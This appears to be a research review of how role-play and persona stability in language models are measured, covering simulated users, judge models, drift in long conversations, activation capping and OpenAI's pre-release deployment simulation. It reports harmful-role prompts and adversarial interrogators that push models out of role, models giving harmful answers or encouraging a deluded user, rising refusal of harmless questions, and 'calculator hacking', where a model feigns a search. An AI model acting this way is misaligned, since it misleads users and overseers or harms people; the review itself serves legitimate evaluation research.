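The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose, with invented scores, that model A gets 4.6 after good lines and 3.6 after weak ones, while model B gets 4.7 and 4.3. B scores higher on either fixed history. But if A's own conversations are good 90 per cent of the time and B's only 20 per cent, A scores higher when each model continues its own conversation, averaging 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 4.50 against B's 0.2 × 4.7 + 0.8 × 4.3 = 4.38.

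Something similar may have happened to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Zhu and colleagues also had the same four models hold their own conversations with simulated users, and scored single replies by the same criteria.

| Model | After good inherited lines | After weak inherited lines | In its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 4.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 4.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 4.34 |
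| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 4.50 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came last with both good and weak inherited lines but third in its own conversations. Weak lines also hurt it more than any other model. The two experiments used different characters and users, so the inherited lines may not fully explain the difference in rank. The ranking hardly changed between good and weak lines. Claude and Gemini swapped places, but they were only 0.01 apart after weak lines.

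In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect on everyday assistant tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget. They looked at cases that one model had passed and another had failed. When the failing model took over the passing model's conversation just before the final reply, it passed 62.5 per cent of the time. When the passing model took over the failing model's conversation, it failed 60.4 per cent of the time. Models that took over their own earlier conversations always got the same result. Reusing only the user's lines from the other model's conversation still changed about half the results. A shared conversation therefore pulls other models' results towards those of the model that first took part in it.

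### Simulators trained on five people

PALATE, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, replaces the fixed history with a simulated user. A general model told to play the user often writes conspicuously literary messages, so the researchers based their simulators on real people. Five volunteers chatted with role-play characters and rated the replies, sending about 1,000 messages each. For each volunteer, the researchers trained a version of a language model to predict that person's next message, or the point at which they would leave.

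The simulators were tested on real conversations not used in training. A judge model saw some of the volunteer's other messages, then had to pick the volunteer's real next message over one written by a simulator. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulator's message half the time. It picked the trained simulators' messages 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 18 per cent for a model that had only been prompted to play the user, and 24 per cent when that model was also given a written profile of the volunteer.

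These averages hide an odd result for one volunteer. The judge mistook the simulator for that person 68 per cent of the time. This is no better than 50 per cent, because the judge could evidently tell the two apart but had them the wrong way round.

The check also doesn't show whether the simulator would still resemble the real person after 20 messages of its own, because the simulator wrote only one message at a time in a conversation that person had made. PALATE is meant to remove this weakness. *UXBench Pro* (2026) describes a harder test where a simulator takes over partway through a real session and continues for several turns. It scores the simulator's wording separately from its behaviour, since a simulator could sound like someone without acting like them.

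The volunteers had also talked to only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so it is partly a guess how they would have reacted to a much duller or more inventive character, and the simulators may suit other DeepSeek models unusually well.

### Sixteen models in their own conversations

Each of 16 models held 100 conversations, two for every combination of five simulated users and ten characters. GPT-5.5 scored single replies and whole conversations. It also scored how satisfied each simulated user would be, using criteria derived from the corresponding volunteer's ratings.

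GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest combined scores, 85.1 and 84.8 out of 100. CoSER-Llama-3.1-70B, a model trained for role-play, came last with 54.6, and MiniMax M2-her, another role-play specialist, came 14th. No model was best for all five users. Qwen3-Max came first with one user and 13th with another, so a single ranking would mislead at least one of those users.

The scores for whole conversations include persona stability, which makes it possible to see what else went with it.

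| Model | Persona stability | Plot progress | Variety | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.86 | 3.19 | 2.81 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.71 | 3.76 | 3.48 | 4.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.41 | 3.81 | 3.65 | 4.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | 4.38 | 1.71 | 1.43 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-Max | 4.04 | 3.47 | 3.28 | 3.42 |

Grok 4.3 kept its characters about as stable as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, but little happened to them. GPT-5.4 was the most stable of the 16 models but only average at advancing the story, much as GPT-5.2 lasted longest on NCP-Bench while covering little of the plot. A fixed dialogue would largely hide differences in how well models advance the story, because someone else has already advanced it before the model writes its line.

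### Interrogators with a plan

If a simulated guest never asks for credit, there is no way to tell whether the innkeeper would give it. An interrogator makes sure the question comes up. *PingPong* (2024) was an early role-play benchmark with an interrogator. In its first version, one model was both interrogator and judge, so the researchers couldn't have another judge rescore a finished conversation.

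*Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* applies the design to three working roles: a healthcare assistant who must not diagnose, a customer-support agent and a financial adviser. The interrogator has six strategies: it can try to talk the model out of its role, probe its ethical limits, lead it into contradictions, confuse it, challenge its authority or manipulate its emotions. It starts with the easier strategies and adapts to the model's replies over a ten-turn conversation.

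As a baseline, the researchers used only attempts to talk the model out of its role. When they added the other strategies, robustness on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.84 to 0.63 for the healthcare assistant, from 0.85 to 0.66 for the adviser and from 0.87 to 0.69 for the support agent. They conclude that testing with one strategy overestimates robustness. This is true of the strategy they chose, which is one of the easiest for a model to resist. Robustness may have fallen because the added strategies were harder rather than because strategies were combined, and only testing each strategy alone would show which.

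The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. For the healthcare role, the researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.71 and 0.68, compared with 0.63 for Llama. All three models are now old. Ethical violations were rare in the first three turns and became much more common after the sixth, so a five-turn test would have missed most of them.

The scoring relies on keywords, so the results need some caution. For the healthcare assistant, "you have" counts as a sign of diagnosis, so a reply beginning "You have every right to be worried" could count as a violation. Drift is measured as the drop in the frequency of role-related words between the first and second halves of a conversation. If the interrogator starts talking about his divorce, the assistant will probably use fewer medical words, which would count as drift even if it stayed entirely in role.

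Three experts' ratings of 60 turns nevertheless agreed well with the automatic scores, with correlations of .82 for keeping the role, .78 for ethical violations and .75 for consistency. The keywords therefore seem to work better than one would expect. But the experts didn't rate drift, the measure a change of subject is most likely to distort, and they rated ethical violations as somewhat more serious than the automatic scores indicated.

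Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Persona*, propose rules that look at what the character does instead of counting words.

| Test | What the user does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memory | Recalls a beer they had together yesterday | The character denies it | The character confirms it, or says that it is an AI |
| Out-of-role request | Asks the character to bake a carrot cake | The character refuses in its own manner | The character supplies a recipe or a stock refusal |
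| Hostility | Threatens or swears | The character reacts as that person would, perhaps by withdrawing | The model gives a standard safety message |

A model can fail each of the first two tests in opposite ways, by giving in to the user or by leaving the fiction, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The rules still need adapting to each character. The innkeeper might be glad to bake a cake, and if she served 40 people last night, she could reasonably say she doesn't remember the beer. The rule against saying "I am an AI" also needs an exception for someone who sincerely asks.

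Dror and colleagues give the example of Evelyn, a teenage character who vapes. Her mother, played by the character's developer, sarcastically told her to keep vaping and choose the flowers for her funeral. Evelyn scoffed, complained about the sarcasm and went back to her phone, which passes the hostility test. But the developer already knew how to talk to the character, and the researchers didn't try the same lines on a version with an ordinary short prompt. The example illustrates the rule but doesn't show that their more elaborate design made the difference.

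### Simulated users and people

Two studies compared simulated users with people doing the same tasks. The tasks were customer service requests, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, so neither study tested a dramatic character.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 models played customers in the same 165 tasks, served by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with models. The models were wordier and more polite, and they volunteered too much information at once. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. When the agent made a mistake, people complained, but the models tended to try another approach without complaining. The researchers describe these conditions as an "easy mode" for the agent.

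They also combined behaviour, ratings and outcomes into an index of how closely a simulator matched people. Separate groups of people scored 92.9 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Stronger models aren't reliably better simulators, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9 and the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3. Four models that their developers had trained to imitate people scored between 46.5 and 66.9. This is a reason for caution about trained simulators in general, although, unlike PALATE's, none of the four had learned from the particular people it was meant to represent.

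Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers gave success rates that were too low on some tasks and too high on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer. On other tasks, its success rate fell from 60 per cent with simulated customers to 39.0 per cent with people. Part of the first gap may be an artefact of how the researchers chose those tasks. They picked them because all five simulated runs had failed, but a sixth might well have succeeded. Chance selection explains the second gap less easily, because 60 per cent is not an extreme result.

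The causes of failure also differed. The researchers attributed 62 per cent of failed conversations with people mainly to the user, who might, for example, have misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. With simulators, the figure was 40 per cent. Simulation also represented some groups less accurately than others, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

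It's uncertain how far this applies to drama. A guest at the inn has no order number to reveal too early, but patience and politeness matter there too. A simulator that never gets irritated would make the innkeeper look more stable than she is. One told to be difficult, like the player in NCP-Bench, could make her look less stable than she would be with ordinary guests. The best evidence from role-play itself is that PALATE's judge usually identified the prompted simulators.

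### How well judge models agree with people

All these designs except the keyword scoring depend on judge models, and how well those models agree with people depends a lot on the question. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of memory in role-play, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at .82 and .84 with those of two human raters, nearly as closely as the raters' scores correlated with each other (.88). *EvolvingWorld* (2026) reports that a judge model chose the same winner as most human raters in 90 to 100 per cent of comparisons, depending on which quality of a character was being judged. Some of those comparisons were probably easy, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro against the much older GPT-4o.

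Other results are less encouraging. In *CPO* (2025), the best of three judges chose the right conversation in only 73.9 per cent of pairs on which all five human raters agreed, and did worse where people disagreed. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more basic skill by showing models a line from a novel, script or video and asking which of several people had spoken it. People were right 90.8 per cent of the time and the best model 68.8 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to models, because the researchers kept only cases that another model had found hard, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, a judge that mistakes one character for another can't reliably assess whether either was in character.

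Agreement on quality also doesn't mean that a judge can predict which replies users will like. Zhu and colleagues took pairs of replies that a volunteer had rated differently and asked a judge to pick the higher-rated one. With general criteria for good role-play, the judge was right about 51 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With criteria drawn from that volunteer's past ratings, it was right 61 per cent of the time. In both cases, the judge could see the volunteer's next message.

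Rankings can also change with the judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro rescored part of PALATE, their rankings for single replies correlated with GPT-5.5's at .89 and .84, but their rankings for whole conversations correlated at only .70 and .53. The whole-conversation scores matter most here because persona stability over time is a property of the whole conversation.

A judge model can be consistent without being right. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which concerns service tasks, reports that judge models agreed with themselves 98.2 per cent of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2 per cent of the time. A benchmark's scoring can also be wrong. In the study with 451 people, which used a different, earlier benchmark, participants thought that 70.6 per cent of the conversations the benchmark had marked as failures were successful.

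### When a fixed script is the right test

There is a good case for fixed scripts because they are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and every model faces the same situation. In a free conversation, one model's innkeeper may meet a guest who pays in advance while another's meets a swindler, so the difference in their scores may be luck. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* defends simulated users on similar grounds, as tools for rapid, reproducible development.

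This defence is strongest when the researcher's question is partly about the history itself. Suppose a studio updates its model and the innkeeper starts giving credit at a line where she used to refuse it. Because nothing else has changed, the studio knows the update is responsible, provided it has run the scene often enough to rule out chance. A script also helps test for a rare but serious failure, such as the innkeeper agreeing that she made a promise when she didn't, which might not come up in a thousand free conversations.

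Fixed histories are also good for testing judges. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) uses pairs of dialogues that differ only in the last reply, so a judge's preference can't come from anything earlier. Tests that continue another model's lines also reproduce what users will experience on the day a company replaces the model behind a companion app, because the new model continues from the old one's lines.

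None of this justifies using a fixed script to estimate how often a model will leave its role in real use, or to say which of two models will do so less often, because a repeatable test can give the same wrong ranking every time. Free conversations can also produce consistent rankings. When Zhu and colleagues repeated every combination of user, character and model, the two sets of rankings had correlations of at least .96.

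Replaying real users' conversations, as OpenAI has done, makes the user's lines genuine, but people wrote those lines in reply to an earlier model. Simulated users avoid that problem but introduce their own distortions. To find out which error is smaller for role-play, researchers would have to test the same models with all three designs and then have people talk to each model. Zhu and colleagues haven't done this last step for their 16 models, because the same five volunteers would have to hold long conversations with each one.

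## Long conversations: leaving a role and leaving the default persona

A model that stays in character for ten turns may not do so for a hundred, and most role-play datasets stop at about ten. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues ran conversations of 102 rounds, each with one user message and one reply. Seven models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, such as Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and the vampire Lestat. Only about one in 10,000 conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT logs, is that long, so the study is more a stress test than a reflection of ordinary use.

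### How Gaston turned into an assistant

Each character had two kinds of conversation. In the first, an interviewer asked about childhood, fears and favourite books. In the second, the user sent messages that real people had typed to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe and a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The models wrote all their own replies, but the user's messages came from a fixed list and did not depend on what the character had just said.

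The researchers then cut each conversation at ten points, from the beginning to round 102, and asked the model the same test questions at each point. Gaston got the same 450 safety questions before the conversation began, after 11 rounds, after 22, and so on. Because the questions never changed, any difference in the answers must come from the conversation before them.

The characters increasingly strayed from their own histories and speaking styles, and mentioned more often that they were language models. This happened in both kinds of conversation, but more when the user wanted recipes and travel plans. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved from the character's known traits towards those of the same model with no character assigned.

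A muddled character and one who is turning into the assistant would both score badly. To tell them apart, the researchers looked for word patterns that separated a character's replies from the plain model's. At first, Gemini's Gaston had patterns such as "magnificent", while the plain model had "as an AI". As the conversations went on, the characters' patterns became rarer and the plain model's became more common. By the last round, the researchers found 41 per cent fewer patterns that separated the two (95 per cent interval 36.5 to 45.7). This is good evidence that a fading role gives way to the default persona, since confusion alone wouldn't make the replies more like one particular speaker. The figure counts patterns without regard to how much each one matters, so it doesn't measure how much of the character was lost.

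Losing the character made the models safer in one respect. At the start, they answered more harmful questions in character than without a role. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first began to explain how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 interview questions it refused. A publisher would welcome that refusal, but it was out of character for Lestat. The interviews also made the models refuse more harmless questions. A model playing the witch Mary Sibley at first helped a user stage a massacre for a television show, but later refused.

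Larger models faded less. On questions about the character's own life, each step up in size class reduced the loss by about 18 percentage points, but even the largest models faded somewhat. A judge model gave these scores, and one of the researchers checked 250 by hand. The judge and the researcher agreed on 98 per cent of refusals, but they agreed only slightly more often than chance on the quality of answers to general instructions, so the safety results are more reliable than those on general helpfulness.

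Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the character description has less effect as a conversation grows. Drift can appear in fewer than a hundred rounds. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues had already found significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

The list of tasks also makes it unusually hard for a model to stay in character as Gaston. It includes "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", and it jumps from sugar cravings to the Panama Canal. Players who wanted Gaston's company would rarely talk like this. The task conversations are a better guide to how well a model would keep an assigned persona as a tutor or shop assistant, where users mostly want help.

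### Do famous characters last longer?

A model has read a great deal about Gaston, but this may not help it much to play him. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (earlier titled *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*), Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 109 well-known characters with 102 invented ones, using profiles in the same format. In single-question interviews, fame raised scores by at most 0.07 points on a five-point scale. In longer scenes with three characters, invented characters scored higher with all five models, by 1.7 to 4.5 points out of 100, but only one of the differences was statistically significant.

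With three of the models, the researchers varied the length of the scenes from 6 to 24 turns. The longer a scene ran, the worse the famous characters did relative to the invented ones. One possible reason is that what a model learned about Gaston in training competes with what has happened to him in the scene, while an invented hunter has no history outside it. All eight characters in the 102-round study were famous, so a small part of their decline may have come from losing an early advantage.

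### Changes that have a reason

Those conversations included no events that could have changed Gaston. In a story with events, a character's mood should change, so Qi and colleagues score identity and state separately in their scheme, Dynamic Persona Coherence.

Their system records the character's state as three numbers from 0 to 10: mood, sense of purpose and ability to cope with stress. Mood can change by one or two points after an important event. The other two change more slowly, typically by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The researchers ran five characters through 100 to 150 turns in which early successes gave way to failures and public criticism. With an ordinary character prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.95 out of 1 for fixed traits but only 0.57 for mood. With the full system, the averages were 1.00 and 0.98.

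These models, all fairly old now, mostly remembered who the character was but failed to give her the right feelings. A character's traits and feelings can also interfere with each other. When Lisa Chen, an anxious and introverted journalist, won a major award, an ordinary prompt made her confident, which contradicted her traits. The full system made her happy but still unsure of herself.

The size of the improvement is less convincing. The ordinary prompts held mood at the neutral midpoint throughout, which may have caused part of their low score. The full system also rewrites replies that its scorer rates poorly, and the researchers reported results from that same scorer. Two other judge models still preferred the full system.

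### Measuring distance from the assistant

The default persona can drift too. Lu and colleagues tracked this drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B along what they call the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates the assistant from other roles.

To compute the axis, they wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model discarded replies that didn't perform the role. The axis is the model's average activations as its ordinary self minus its average across all the fully played roles. The position of a new reply's activations along this axis is a single number, which is higher when the model is more like its usual self.

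They then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. In coding and writing, the models being tested stayed close to their usual position. In the other two subjects, they moved well away from it, whichever model played the user. In one case study, Qwen began by hedging about its own consciousness and ended by telling a user with a worried family, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

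The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from one reply to the next. Drift may therefore be less gradual than the word suggests, and a model that has drifted may come back soon after the user changes the subject.

Position on the axis is also only a rough guide to behaviour. The researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles, asked it something harmless and then made a harmful request. The further the model was from the assistant after the first reply, the more often it complied, but the correlations of .39 to .52 leave at least 73 per cent of the variation unexplained. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives many more harmful replies.

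### Activation capping

If leaving the assistant's region makes harm more likely, holding the model inside it should help. Activation capping does this while the model writes. With *h* for the activations at one layer, *v* for the axis and *τ* for the lowest position allowed, the rule is

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0).

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2*v* and brings the position up to 5. Lu and colleagues applied the rule to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

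They tested it on 1,100 prompts that cast the model as someone willing to do harm. Without capping, the prompts succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Capping removed nearly 60 per cent of the harmful replies, or roughly half according to Anthropic's summary of the research. An attack that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would still succeed about one time in three after a 60 per cent reduction.

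Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some settings improved them slightly. But the researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and limits, so new tests might show a smaller benefit or a larger drop in scores.

They also repeated the troubling conversations with capping on. The capped Qwen answered more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. However, they reused the user messages written to the uncapped model, and a user who got sensible answers might never have sent the later ones.

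None of the four capability tests measures role-play, so it is not known how much capping would impair a model playing a game character. The capped Qwen still played an insider-trading broker, but it steered his customers towards legal alternatives. A game studio might want that behaviour in a shopkeeper but find it useless in a villain.

### Opposite directions

A game character usually fails by turning back into the assistant, while a deployed assistant fails by turning into something else.

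| | Assigned role | Default persona |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Luz de Araujo and colleagues: 102 rounds, fixed user messages | Lu and colleagues: up to 15 turns, simulated users |
| Usual direction | Towards the assistant | Away from the assistant |
| Talk that speeds it up | Recipes, travel plans and other tasks | Emotional confidences, questions about the model's inner life |
| Talk that slows it down | Questions about the character | Coding, editing and practical advice |

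Practical requests help a model stay in the assistant persona but gradually lead it to drop a character it is playing. Leaving a role and leaving the default persona may therefore have the same cause: the model tends to reply as whoever would normally answer the message. When a model playing Gaston is asked for shortbread, the request suits a helpful assistant better than it suits Gaston. Lu and colleagues' simulated users asked a model in its assistant persona what the air tastes like "when the tokens run out", a question better suited to a mystic.

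Before capping, Qwen moved in both directions during the conversation with the insider-trading broker. Questions about the broker's background took it further from the default assistant persona, and questions about how to research investments brought it back. It had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but when the user later asked about a fake passport, it refused in half of its attempts. The user had unintentionally undone the role by asking for ordinary advice.

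This can't be the whole explanation, because roles also faded in the interviews, where the questioner addressed the character. The length of the conversation probably has its own effect.

### Newer models

All ten models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They took 40 stories that the models couldn't have known, stopped each a little past the middle and let a model play the main characters from there. At five points, they interviewed a copy of each character about its knowledge, relationships and values. Average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the typical character showed no decline.

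The newer models may be better at staying in character, but the test was also easier. Its stories typically ran for 18 rounds and kept giving the characters reasons to show their personas. The averages also hide some failures, since 17 per cent of GPT-5.5's characters and 34 per cent of Qwen3.7-Plus's didn't pass the study's check that the persona was present throughout.

Zhang and colleagues found another way that models leave a role. Whenever a character faced a consequential choice, they removed the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and memories, and asked the model to choose again. A judge placed both actions on a scale that ran from giving way to holding back, pressing on, openly opposing, and finally crossing a line by force or deceit. On about three choices in four, the action chosen without the persona already suited the character. The persona produced a suitable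 action of a different strength on only 7 to 18 per cent of choices, depending on the model.

When the model and the character differed, the model was more often the cautious one. Isolde Varne, for example, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She said so in every interview and scored 100 for her traits, but she backed down at a moment that called for force, as the model did without her persona. Across all the characters, interview scores hardly predicted how much the persona changed their choices (correlations ranged from −.22 to +.09). Contreras found a similar gap between self-report and behaviour.

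This weakened the stories. The central conflict was resolved in 39 of the 40 original stories, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. Most replays came to a standstill because the characters kept their original goals but waited instead of pursuing them. Asking the characters only who they were would not have revealed this problem.

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the default persona in long conversations with real people. It used 57 working sessions, mostly programming, donated by 29 users of coding assistants. The researchers copied a session at various points and, in each copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A model might say it has no preferences in a new conversation, but choose Python and praise it after hours of debugging. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded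 like the trained assistant, and the researchers compared each answer with one given after meaningless text of the same length.

After one very long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after the filler text. The shift appeared early, didn't grow steadily, and persisted when the software condensed the earlier conversation. In a later extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

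The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found that Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed on whether it had moved towards the assistant or away. They did agree that Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the order of the models is more reliable than the size of each shift. The very long session also came from a Claude model, so many of the 23 models were continuing another model's lines.

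A model that admits to liking Python has not taken on a new identity. When Ding and colleagues asked the models about their identity, the answers stayed close to the top score. This change is much milder than Qwen's encouragement of a deluded user, and the two may be different phenomena. Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near their usual position, and when Ding and colleagues adjusted activations along one direction they tested, the behavioural score didn't recover. Researchers therefore need to examine what a model writes as well as its activations.

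A short reminder inserted before the question restored the scores of nearly all the models. But the reminder described them as AI assistants without aesthetic preferences, which is almost the answer to the question, and other kinds of reminder worked about as well.

### Does keeping a role predict keeping the default persona?

Staying in a role can conflict with keeping the default persona in a single model. Lu and colleagues made models commit to roles more fully by moving them away from the assistant persona. The model playing Lestat became safer as the character faded.

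Jun and colleagues found that every model scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower in longer scenes when playing immoral characters than when playing moral ones. They also compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from before and after the training stage at which it learned to write replies that people prefer. Fidelity to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7 out of 100, while fidelity to immoral ones fell from 13.4 to 7.0. The training that makes an assistant more agreeable seems to have made the model worse at playing immoral characters, although the researchers didn't measure whether it also made the assistant more stable.

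The models hadn't entirely lost the ability to play villains. Jun and colleagues ran two smaller models with the full character profile and again with a profile stripped of its immoral parts. For each possible next word, they subtracted the score under the stripped profile from the score under the full one, then added the difference to the full-profile score. A cruel word that scores 2 with the full profile and 1 with the stripped profile ends up with 3. This more than doubled Qwen3-8B's fidelity to immoral characters, from 6.4 to 14.4, without retraining. The method works in roughly the opposite direction to activation capping, and nobody has tested how it affects safety.

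In the 102-round study, however, larger models stayed in character better, and their safety and instruction-following declined less during role-play. General ability may help with both kinds of stability, even if each model has to trade some of one for the other.

None of these studies measured both leaving a role and leaving the default persona in the same models, but *ANIMASK* and *ContextEcho* have three models in common. In *ANIMASK*, GPT-5.5 made choices its character would accept 86 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80 per cent for Kimi K2.6. In the *ContextEcho* coding sessions, Sonnet 5 shifted less than GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.6 shifted a lot in a small pilot. Kimi ranks last in both studies and the other two models swap places, so these results give no basis for claiming a correlation.

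A proper test of whether stability in a role goes with stability in the default persona would give several dozen models the same long conversations, once in character and once as themselves, and control for general ability. The choice of characters could decide the result. A patient pharmacist shares most of the default assistant's values, so a model that plays her well for a hundred rounds may be drawing on the same habits that keep it steady as itself. It has to set some of those habits aside to play the vampire Lestat well. The two kinds of stability could therefore be positively correlated when the characters are all like the pharmacist and negatively correlated when they are all like Lestat, even with the same models.

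## OpenAI's deployment simulation: a direct check of forecasts against real use

None of the persona studies so far compared its scores with what the same models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave, for example by inventing facts or writing hateful content, and then counted how often it did so after release. The study doesn't involve drama, but it is a rare direct test of predictive validity and gives some idea of how accurate such forecasts can be.

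### Replaying real conversations

Suppose GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2. The researchers choose messages at random from users' recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and delete everything after each one. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. A third model grades that reply for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader applies the same instructions to GPT-5.4's replies to users.

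Using one grader makes the two rates comparable, but it hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses subtle flattery, it will miss it both before and after the release, and the forecast will look accurate.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 categories of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced the forecasts. These weren't strictly pre-release forecasts, because the researchers had improved the simulation after the model came out. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

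### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI already had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had responded badly. The researchers could compare how well these prompts and the simulation predicted whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common with a new model. Across three changes of model, there were 27 predictions for each method.

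| Change in the real rate | Simulated deployment correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| By less than that | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation did better than the other method only on large changes. Neither did much better than chance on small changes, which matter less and are partly noise.

Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts failed to predict concerned extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts gave no prediction, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation predicted 9 of 10 large changes correctly and the prompts predicted 7 of 10, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the simulation predicts better.

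Another miss involved violent wrongdoing. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, but such replies in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A model can get worse at resisting the hardest requests while giving fewer bad replies to the requests people usually make. Similarly, a persona test with a relentlessly hostile player could suggest that a model's persona has become less stable when it has become more stable in ordinary play.

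The difficult prompts weren't drama scenes, though, so their score doesn't directly measure how well scripted scenes predict behavior in real use. To find out, OpenAI would have to run such scenes on each of its models and compare the results with the same real rates.

### Predicting the rate

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale.

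That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because every model invents facts far more often than it writes extremist propaganda. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about .88 between forecast and outcome, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about .87.

Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of whether the simulation would be more accurate than this assumption of no change, and it wasn't (*p* = .66). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. They point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times; it was closer in three of the other nine. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change.

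The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer guess.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. This removed any error caused by using old conversations, but the largest errors remained. They came mostly from differences between the simulation's software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

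This is encouraging for tests that continue another model's conversation, since continuing from GPT-5.2's lines caused relatively minor problems. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same company and probably write alike. Zhu and colleagues found larger problems when models continued from lines much flatter than their own.

The simulation was better at discovering calculator hacking than at measuring how often it happened. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. The simulation can't be relied on to discover much rarer problems. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

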